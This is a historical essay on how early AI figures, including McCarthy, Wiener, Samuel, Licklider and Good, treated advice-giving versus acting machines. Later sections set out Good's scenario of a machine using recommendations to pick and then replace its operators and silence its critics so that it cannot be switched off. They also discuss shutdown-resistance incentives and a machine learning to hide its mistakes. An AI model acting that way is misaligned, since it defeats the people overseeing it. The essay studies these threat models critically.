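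Bar-Hillel had predicted roughly this kind of trouble. McCarthy had hoped that complications would be easy to add once the principle was clear, but with this method they were harder to add than he had hoped. SRI soon gave Shakey a different planner, STRIPS, which listed the facts that each action made true or false and assumed that everything else stayed the same. This sped up planning, which made the robot a better agent.

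### SHRDLU, story readers and Cyc

Other well-known programs of the period also took in language and gave answers. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, answered typed questions about a simulated tabletop of toy blocks and moved the blocks with a simulated robot arm. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs in the 1970s that read short stories and answered questions about events missing from the text, such as whether a man who ordered a meal had eaten it. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to collect the everyday knowledge that McCarthy's program would have needed. People entered this knowledge by hand as logical sentences.

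The programs that Winograd, Schank and Lenat built are weak evidence for a claim, made in 2012, that the three had found tool AI obvious. Winograd's SHRDLU obeyed commands as well as answering questions. Schank's story readers and Lenat's Cyc had no means of acting, but a program doesn't need one to understand stories.

### MYCIN and the doctor's decision

The clearest early case of a machine advising a person who made the decision was MYCIN, an expert system for choosing antibiotics that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s. A doctor answered the program's questions about a patient with a serious infection. MYCIN then inferred which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs and doses, and the doctor wrote the prescription.

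MYCIN contained several hundred rules taken from specialists. One rule was, in effect, that if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain purple stain), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. Each rule carried a number for the strength of the evidence, in this case 0.7 out of 1. The program worked backwards from the goal of choosing a treatment. It needed to identify the organism first, so it looked for rules that could do that and asked the doctor only for the facts those rules required.

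The doctor could interrupt MYCIN to ask why it had requested a piece of information, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could ask to see the chain of rules behind it. MYCIN's developers considered these explanations essential because they did not expect doctors to accept advice without reasons. The explanations also let a doctor catch mistakes, such as a rule that relied on a test result the laboratory had since corrected. Karnofsky later asked for similar explanations from tool AI.

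In a 1979 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice on ten cases of meningitis. They collected a treatment for each case from MYCIN and from nine human sources, including five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty. Eight outside experts then judged the treatments without knowing which came from the computer. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five specialists.

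With eight experts each judging ten cases, MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, which is practically a tie. The low scores all round also suggest that the judges often disagreed about what counted as acceptable. Still, the study is good evidence that, on one disease, MYCIN advised about as well as the specialists an ordinary doctor would have called in.

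MYCIN never went into routine use. The obstacles were practical and legal, and none was a fear that the program would act against anyone's wishes. A consultation could take half an hour at a terminal, and the doctor had to type in facts already in the patient's chart, because the program ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records. It covered only a few kinds of infection. It was also unclear who would be liable if a patient died after a doctor followed or ignored its advice.

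McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used MYCIN to show what expert systems lacked. MYCIN had facts about bacteria and drugs but no concept of a patient who lives through time and can die. If told that someone had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended. A doctor knows this and replaces the lost fluid first.

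In McCarthy's example, keeping a doctor in charge is a matter of ordinary safety, because MYCIN has less understanding than a person. McCarthy's remedy was to give programs more common sense, and each success would weaken this particular argument for the doctor. People who worry about superhuman machines have the opposite problem, because the adviser they imagine knows more than the person who has to approve its plan. The MYCIN team did not discuss that case and had no reason to, since their program dealt with meningitis.

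### What McCarthy wanted robots to want

McCarthy eventually wrote about which motives a machine ought to have. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asked what a robot would have to know about its own mind to carry out the tasks people give it, and answered "quite a lot". For example, a robot often has to realise that nothing in its memory settles a question and that it must look for information elsewhere. McCarthy suggested that the robot could use logic to establish that a question is unsettled, by showing that its beliefs would remain consistent whichever answer it added to them.

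McCarthy said that some features of human consciousness would be useful to a robot and that others, including emotions, would not. He thought human emotions and motives were probably much further from what designers should want than human self-awareness was. He also advised against copying the way a person's subgoals can become separated from the larger goal they once served, as when someone starts saving money for a purpose and ends up hoarding it.

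This is the nearest that McCarthy's writing on robots comes to later concerns about AI. A machine whose subgoals take over could certainly be dangerous, but his remedy was to organise the robot's goals better, and the robot would still act on them. McCarthy (1997) makes this plain in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, where he lists what a robot must be able to observe about itself, including its goals, its intentions and the choices of action open to it. He claimed that understanding one's own choices amounts to free will. He thought robots would function well with few if any human emotions "if that is how we choose to build them". A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no driving goal to observe, so McCarthy was describing an agent.

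McCarthy had given his main reason against building robots with emotions more bluntly in a draft for a general audience, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983). He wrote that people already have enough trouble working out their duties to one another and to animals, without building robots that anyone could feel sorry for. He did not want to make machines to which people could reasonably ascribe rights or duties, and he asked who would want "a bunch of whining robots" that had to go to jail for bad behaviour. He was objecting to the moral and legal nuisance of having to treat a machine as a person, not to the danger a robot might pose.

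The same draft describes one machine that provides information and another that acts. In the first example, a salesman asks his computer for the price of a complicated product. The computer contacts other companies' computers, compares their prices and delivery times, and reports back. The second example is a home thermostat that recognises each member of the family and sets a compromise temperature, giving more weight to people of higher rank, whom it identifies partly by how loudly they speak. Someone in an overheated room has to guess whether the valve is stuck or the thermostat is keeping the room warm for a grandfather.

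McCarthy used the thermostat to argue that people will understand complicated machines more easily if they speak of them as having beliefs and aims. He did not suggest that it display a proposed temperature and let the family decide, although the example was a natural place to recommend such a tool. The omission deserves little weight in a light-hearted article about thermostats, but it fits the rest of his work, in which he moved between machines that report and machines that act without treating the difference as important.

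McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004) also begins with a machine that only gives information, which a person could act on. A household robot warns a neglectful, drug-addicted mother that her baby won't eat and may die without human love. She tells the robot to love the baby itself, and the robot has to work out what to do about that order.

McCarthy thought superhuman machines were possible. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* he wrote that machines would gain more and more intellectual qualities and that "not even human intelligence is a limit", though he expected progress to be slow and compared it with the century between Mendel's peas and the genetic code. But he drew no warning from this, and he did not propose that such machines should only give advice. Of the programs described here, MYCIN came closest to a tool, and its builders left the prescription to doctors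 because that is how medical consultation works. On this evidence Yudkowsky was right about McCarthy. However, McCarthy wrote a great deal over some fifty years, and a single passage recommending an advice-only machine as a protection against superhuman intelligence would change that judgement.

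## Wiener, Samuel and Licklider in 1960: is a computer only an instrument?

While McCarthy's Advice Taker was still only a plan, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already programmed a computer to learn to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. In 1960 Samuel and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in the journal *Science* about the dangers of such programs. Wiener thought a learning machine could do serious harm by following its instructions. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. In the same year the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would choose the goals and computers would do the routine work. Yudkowsky's list includes none of these men, but for safety reasons Wiener later recommended something close to a tool.

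### Wiener on speed and learning

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street. According to this belief, only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so people can always interfere with what it is doing.

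Wiener began by conceding that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to press it. For these problems to arise, the machine only has to be faster than a person at its task, not more intelligent.

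Learning makes the machine harder to follow. The simplest game-playing program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

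That conclusion is too strong if it means that the programmer can no longer stop the machine. Although he loses at checkers, he can still switch the program off, read its weights and change them. But he can't predict its moves or say what many of them are for, which matters if the program is doing something more important than playing checkers and he has only a few seconds to decide whether to intervene.

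### "The Monkey's Paw" as an argument

Wiener's best-known argument is about instructions. He illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants three wishes to each of three owners. One owner wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send it away.

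The father gets what he asked for, but he also wanted his son to stay alive and didn't think to say so. Anyone who gives an instruction takes many such conditions for granted. A human helper supplies most of them from common sense, whereas a program such as Green's satisfies only those someone has given it.

Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in before a machine's action is complete, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

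Wiener's bottle factory is a better argument than the tales he cited, because nothing in the factory wishes anyone harm. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. That broom only follows its orders literally, as Wiener's argument requires. But the genie of the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, so he is an enemy rather than an obedient servant. Even the monkey's paw is not quite neutral, because in Jacobs's story a holy man enchanted it to teach people a painful lesson.

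Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* in which Wiener had already used "The Monkey's Paw" to warn that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The paper's editor rejected the draft. Minsky later used the same kind of story.

### Machines that recommend war

Wiener thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them.

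If the rules give a point for each enemy base destroyed and subtract one for each base lost, a surprise attack that destroys 40 bases and loses 35 would score 5, and keeping the peace would score 0. The machine would recommend the attack, even if the 35 lost bases were next to the country's largest cities. Wiener warned that a machine of this kind might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. It could do this without controlling any missiles if the generals trusted its recommendation.

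Wiener returned to the subject in a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said that other people wanted machines to tell them when to push the button, while he wanted machines to tell them what would happen if they pushed it under many different circumstances, and also when not to push it.

This is close to Karnofsky's tool, which reports the likely outcomes and leaves the choice to a person. Wiener also gave a safety reason, having just said that a badly chosen criterion could produce a computer that wins the war technically and destroys everything. The idea of restricting a dangerous machine to forecasts was therefore in print by 1964, but Wiener did not propose it as a check on superhuman machines. In the same interview he said that machines did not learn more than people and would not for a long time, if ever.

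Wiener's proposal has two weaknesses. The forecasts would depend on the same kind of war games that he distrusted, and he said himself that there are no experts in atomic war. Also, if officers got used to receiving warnings from a machine about when not to attack, they might treat the absence of a warning as permission.

Wiener put most of the blame on people. He thought the main danger was "intellectual laziness", and that if people let machines take over, it would be suicide, not assassination. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a similar warning from his book *God & Golem, Inc.*, that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us.

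### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers compared Wiener to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would take control of mankind. According to one 1960 headline, experts at IBM, which sold computers, said electronic brains were no threat. Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces some of the main passages from his reply.

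Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie." He argued that it does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

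Samuel's reply works well against Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. But those slaves already had wishes of their own when the Romans bought them, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such wishes.

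Samuel was answering the fear that a machine might rebel, but in Wiener's strongest example, the bottle factory, the machine obeys and needs no intentions of its own. The owner did intend maximum productivity, and each order for more sand and fuel is a subsidiary intention derived from his. Samuel's description of how a machine works therefore also explains how the owner goes bankrupt. He approved the goal and the rules for pursuing it, but he may not see what follows from them until the warehouse is full.

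### What the checkers program shows

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is harder to judge, and his own program is a good test of it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel gave the computer the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that he thought had something to do with the game. He did not know how much each feature mattered, or whether it helped or hurt.

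The program judged a position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

```
score = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn
```

Here f1 might be the player's lead in pieces and f2 the number of moves available. In one of Samuel's two learning methods, the program compared this quick score with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. If a position scored 4 but led, with good play on both sides, to one that scored 7, the quick score was too low, and the program changed the weights to bring the two scores closer together. After many such corrections, its quick scores better predicted what would happen later in the game.

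Samuel's claim is true if "put in" means that the result follows from what the programmer wrote, but false if it means that the programmer knew the result. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, but he couldn't have put in the weights themselves because he didn't know them. Similarly, the rules of checkers fit on one page and determine the best reply to every opening, but someone who has memorised the page does not know those replies. The factory owner needed the claim to be true in the second sense.

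Other writers of the time also underestimated what learning could do here. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) quoted two MIT researchers who said that people often can't explain how they recognise a pattern. Burck added that a researcher who wants a machine to simulate this must still specify how it is done. Asimov's cotton buyer had raised the same difficulty. Samuel's program avoided part of it by learning how to weigh the features, though Samuel still had to list them.

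Samuel's checkers program beat him, but that did not make it an expert. In 1962 it won a famous match game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* re-examines this win using Chinook, a much better checkers program from the 1990s, and reports that the game was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then made a "terrible blunder" that gave Nealey a chance to escape, but he missed it. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail.

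The program also had a version of the monkey's-paw problem, which was harmless because players could discover it by losing a game and then play again. To give the program a sense of direction, Samuel put a large, fixed weight on being ahead in pieces, which usually helps a player win but is not the same as winning. Wiener noticed that checkers programs were clumsy near the end of a game because they kept evaluating moves as they had in the middle, although position matters more than attack when few pieces are left. The programs had no will and were following their instructions, but those instructions no longer fitted the aim of the game.

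Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that people ought to delegate some of their perplexing problems to machines. He did not ask for machines to be limited to giving advice, because he saw no danger that required it.

In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) wrote in his draft that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that people who followed him were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Samuel said that one conclusion of the earlier paper was still valid. Wiener had written there that the dangers of the machine come from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will.

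By then the two men's views were closer than Samuel's tone suggests. Both thought the machine had no will and the mistakes were human. Wiener thought speed and learning would make these mistakes larger and harder to catch, while Samuel expected the benefits to be much greater than the harm. Samuel could point to twenty years of useful computers, but those computers mostly stored and processed information, and few did anything people could not stop in time.

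### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960) published *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in March, two months before Wiener's article, so it was not a reply. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners that depend on each other. A fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider gave people and computers separate jobs. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test these against data, draw the graphs and answer questions. They would also make simple evaluations of proposed actions when there was enough data for a formal analysis.

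Licklider based this division partly on a study of his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

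Licklider was both the study's only subject and its observer. He admitted that the sample was inadequate and joked that the main thing he did was keep records, so the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence about other scientists. The speech experiments are more persuasive, because a computer would clearly have saved those hours. Licklider also noticed that he had been choosing problems according to how much clerical work they needed, so a computer might change which questions he asked as well as how fast he answered them.

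Licklider wanted a partnership because people were better at some things and computers at others; safety was not among his reasons. He expected the balance to change. People would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for AI. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

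Licklider gave no reason to keep people in charge after that. He had already seen that in some large control systems, the human operators mainly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate.

Licklider and Wiener both wrote about the difference in speed between people and computers. Wiener thought it meant that people might intervene too late. Licklider worried that an expensive machine would sit idle while one person thought, and he proposed sharing it among many users.

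Licklider also wanted people to be able to give computers goals instead of step-by-step instructions. He remarked that a traveller from Boston to Los Angeles does not write out the whole route before leaving. He expected that computers would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, the situation in which Wiener thought a badly stated purpose would do harm.

Licklider's partnership offers some protection, although he did not present it that way. He wanted computers to help people find out what their question was by showing them results so they could make corrections and try again. If the father in "The Monkey's Paw" had seen a draft of his first wish, with the source of the £200 written on it, he would have withdrawn it. The protection depends on having time to read the draft, and Licklider warned that a military commander could not count on having more than ten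 minutes for a critical decision.

### Ashby and Engelbart

In 1956, four years before Licklider's paper, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested that machines could make people more capable and published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier". He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and that a machine could increase a person's power of selection much as an engine increases the power of muscles. The person would state the conditions for an answer, and the machine would search until it found one that met them. If the person forgot a condition, the machine could return an answer that violated it.

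Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at SRI, started from a person's whole way of working. He wanted to help people cope better with complicated and urgent problems. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* describes an imagined architect who changes a building's design on a screen and immediately sees the consequences. Neither Engelbart nor Ashby offered intelligence amplification as protection against superhuman machines. Vinge discussed it in 1993 as another route to superhuman intelligence.

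### Later uses of the 1960 arguments

Licklider's ideas had the most immediate effect. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which paid for shared computers and for some of Engelbart's work. The agency funded Project MAC at MIT, whose director, Robert Fano, told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that a computer was like a knife, which can be a tool for eating or a weapon. The comparison suits a program whose user knows what it will do, but not one that finds its own way of carrying out an order. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads Licklider as an advocate of intelligence amplification who also saw that it might be a temporary stage before full automation.

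An argument like Samuel's survives too. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He may well be right about machines that crave power, but his objection, like Samuel's, doesn't apply to the bottle factory, because it has no psychology.

Researchers now cite Wiener mostly for his sentence about purposes. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat it as an early version of the problem of giving AI the right values, and *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, lists it among the early warnings from computer scientists. *Safety without alignment* (2023) objects that people disagree so widely about moral questions that there may be no single purpose that "we really desire", and proposes basing safety on a machine's logical reasoning instead.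 This objection is serious for a machine that is supposed to serve everyone, but it matters much less in the bottle factory example, where the owner knew he did not want to go bankrupt.

Wiener's sentence was also conditional, since it said that people must get the purpose right if they use a machine they cannot stop in time. They could also try to avoid such machines by using tools that wait for a person's decision. Wiener suggested this for nuclear weapons in 1964, but he did not make it a general rule.

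## Good's ultraintelligent machine as an adviser

I. J. Good expected machines to learn more than people within the century, while Wiener thought in 1964 that this would take a long time, if it ever happened. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Between 1959 and 1982 he published at least five papers that discuss machines more intelligent than any person. He often pictured them giving people designs, suggestions and answers, and in 1962 he called them oracles. But he did not recommend limiting them to advice as a safety measure, and in 1970 he explained how a machine could use advice to make sure that nobody switched it off.

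### A lecture on perceptrons

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell squares from circles without anyone programming the difference. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), defines an organisation as learning if experience leads it to improve its procedure for pursuing its aim.

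Good also predicted that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. "The important thing", he wrote, "will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

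In 1959, Good relied on the machine's aim as the safeguard and put no limit on what the machine could do. This fits his definition of learning, in which experience changes the procedure but not the aim. A checkers program can change all its weights and still play to win. But the definition doesn't cover a machine that designs another machine, because the first machine could give the second a different aim. "Serving human beings" is also so brief that it would fit a machine that kept everyone safe by locking them indoors.

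### Oracles under the United Nations

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a much larger budget would probably buy the intelligence of a baby, and a little more would buy that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed all this would happen by 1978.

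Good thought that machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could make useful political and economic suggestions. These would be needed to make up for problems the machines themselves caused, since they would increase the population by eliminating diseases and put people out of work by designing efficient robots. He added, half joking, that the suggestions would be effective if they were sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". This is also a serious concern, because people who obey a machine for its impressive box are not checking what it tells them.

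Good wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, he expected them to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. In Jones's *Colossus*, published four years later, two defence computers link up similarly and the result is a dictatorship. Machines that could merge with the other side's machine on their own initiative would already be making foreign policy, but Good did not discuss what the American and Soviet governments would think of the merger.

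Good used the word "oracle" for superhuman machines about four decades before the term "Oracle AI" came into use, but his oracles did more than answer questions. Although the low-grade robots would take their orders from people, their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, which would communicate continually with the robots' bodies. A machine that suggests an economic policy and also moves the robots in the factories is not an oracle in the later sense. Good also gave the United Nations control to prevent conflict between machines, rather than to protect people from a machine's own plans.

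Good considered that a machine might be selfish and refuse to design a better one that would replace it. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That would keep progress going, but it would also make a selfish machine more powerful.

### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one able to outdo even the cleverest person by a wide margin in "all the intellectual activities", and argued from the definition in four steps:

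1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step relies on people having designed the first machine. If that machine is a much better designer than they are, it ought to be able to design an even better one, unless the first is already the best possible.

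The fourth step is less secure. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale. If each machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better, the scores are 150, 225, 338 and so on, passing 5,000 by the tenth successor. If the first improvement is 50 points and each later one is half as large as the one before, the scores are 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and never reach 200. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion, and even that would not look like one if each design took thirty years. The argument is a good one for thinking that the first machine could improve on itself, but it does not prove that the improvements would be large or fast. James Barrat nevertheless calls Good's passage "a simple and elegant proof" in an extract from his book that Gizmodo published.

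Good thought they would be large because a little more money would buy much more intelligence. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this. A few paragraphs later he cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's, and remarked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. He was joking, but whales are a fair reason to doubt that adding neurons is enough to make something ultraintelligent.

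Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1959, before the 1965 paper that Burden et al. credit with first stating it. In a note to his 1962 essay, he traced the idea to the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close in 1949, in lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He said that, above a critical level of complexity, each automaton could produce a more complex one and the process could become "explosive". Asimov also came close in 1950, when he wrote of mathematicians who used each brain to calculate the next.

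Good also estimated the machine's value in money. Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". On these figures, £100 million would be a fair price for a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the machine. But Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If the machine were equally likely to do a megakeynes of good or of harm, its expected benefit would be zero, and even £100 would be too much to pay for that chance. His opening sentence about survival therefore depends on people being able to control the machine.

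### The docility proviso

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular because it relies on the machine for advice on its own control. People want a method of control because they can't be sure that the machine will act in their interests. A docile machine will probably give good advice, but people had less to fear from it anyway, and a hostile one may recommend a flawed method. People can't always tell whether the advice is good, because the machine understands machines better than they do.

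There are partial ways out of the circle. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone told that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051 can multiply them to check, without trusting the source. Similarly, if the machine's method of control came with a mathematical proof that a short, well-understood program could check, people would not have to trust the machine about the proof. They would still have to decide whether the statement it proved was what they meant by control. People could also ask a weaker machine, whose reasoning they can still follow, for a method of control before building the stronger one. Good mentioned neither possibility when he stated the proviso.

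He did not claim that the machine would be docile, either. Taken literally, his sentence means that if the machine won't explain how to control it, people will have to invent at least one more thing, the controls.

Docility would have to come from the machine's education. Good expected people to teach it much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. He thought this would be easier if the machine was "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activity is concrete. A teacher can see, for example, whether it has put a cup on the table. But the machine would then have a body before anyone knew whether it was docile. Teachers can also reinforce only the behavior they notice, so a machine punished for its mistakes may learn either to avoid them or to hide them.

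Even a reliable answer from the first machine might not apply for long, because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People would need new advice about each design from the machine that produced it.

Good also described a more modest helper that people could still check. He thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers working very closely together. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a computer could serve as a mathematician's "rough paper", and Good thought chess players could already use one this way. The idea resembles Licklider's partnership, and both men treated it as a stage on the way to something else. Good expected its successes by about 1980 to encourage large grants for further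 development.

### How advice could defeat the power switch

A seemingly simpler method of control, which needs no advice from the machine, is to switch it off. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing did not claim that this would work, and said that even if it did, the human species would feel greatly humbled. Wiener had pointed out that an operator may not know when to press the switch. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, added that the machine might choose the operator.

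In the passage, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, the machine first recommends its own operators and says that they should be well paid. It selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It then replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, has them imprisoned or executed.

At the start of this sequence, the machine only has to give advice. A personnel office could appoint the older men because they were experienced and cheerful, and a finance ministry could approve the robots because they cost less than wages. Good attributes the later steps to the machine, but people could carry those out too, with newspapers printing the ridicule and police making the arrests. The machine needs no weapons or motors of its own if enough people follow its recommendations, and each of the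 first few looks like ordinary good management.

The obvious defence is to refuse the machine's advice about its own supervision. A government could follow its advice on medicine and steel while a separate body, which never consulted the machine, appointed the operators. This would block the route Good described, so the danger is less inevitable than his quick list of steps suggests. Indirect routes would be harder to block. A recommendation to raise the retirement age could change who applied for the operator's job, and a sensible-looking budget cut could reduce funding for the inspectors. To be safe, people would have to recognise which of thousands of recommendations affected control of the switch.

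In Asimov's stories, the Machines removed their opponents from important jobs through their answers, and Multivac used a printed card to direct a boy to a lever. Good, who had written in 1965 that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", turned this kind of plot into an argument about an actual proposal, the power switch. His argument is limited in the same way as the stories, because it shows that the switch could fail but not how likely that is.

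It also leaves out why a machine would resist being switched off. Burden et al. report a later answer from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, that a system can't achieve any goal if it no longer exists. A machine that aims to eliminate malaria, for example, has a reason to keep running until malaria is gone. They also describe an attempt by Soares and colleagues to solve this by making the machine assign a value to being shut down. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine tries to make people press the shutdown button. If it is set so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, the machine has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

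Good concluded that people must, if possible, keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. This is essentially his advice of 1959, with a better reason for it. If people can't rely on being able to stop the machine, what it is trying to do matters much more. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because rival politicians and newspapers help voters watch a politician, and no politician is vastly more intelligent than all the people watching.

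A tool with no goals would not scheme to stay switched on, but people could entrench it by asking the wrong question. Suppose the personnel office asks a simple ranking program which applicants for operator would keep the machine running for the most hours a year. The program would rank highest the applicants who would never switch the machine off. Monitoring the program's motives wouldn't help, because it has none. The office would have to notice that it had asked for the wrong kind of operator.

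Good wanted people to start an association to consider such dangers. He argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon deserved attention, because the repercussions would be enormous, whether good or bad. He said he raised the matter mainly in the hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. But he had not given up on machines as political advisers, and the same paper mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation.

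### Asking the machine about ethics

Twelve years later, in a 1982 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good wrote that philosophical problems were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years. He asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He thought one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

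This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his 1970 warning. If a machine can protect itself by recommending who operates it, it can protect itself more thoroughly by recommending a morality. In 1965 Good had asked whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete ultraintelligent machine. Under the 1982 plan, people would ask the machine that question. If it answered that dismantling a thinking machine is murder, its operators might decide it was wrong to switch it off, and they would not have to be replaced with robots to keep it running.

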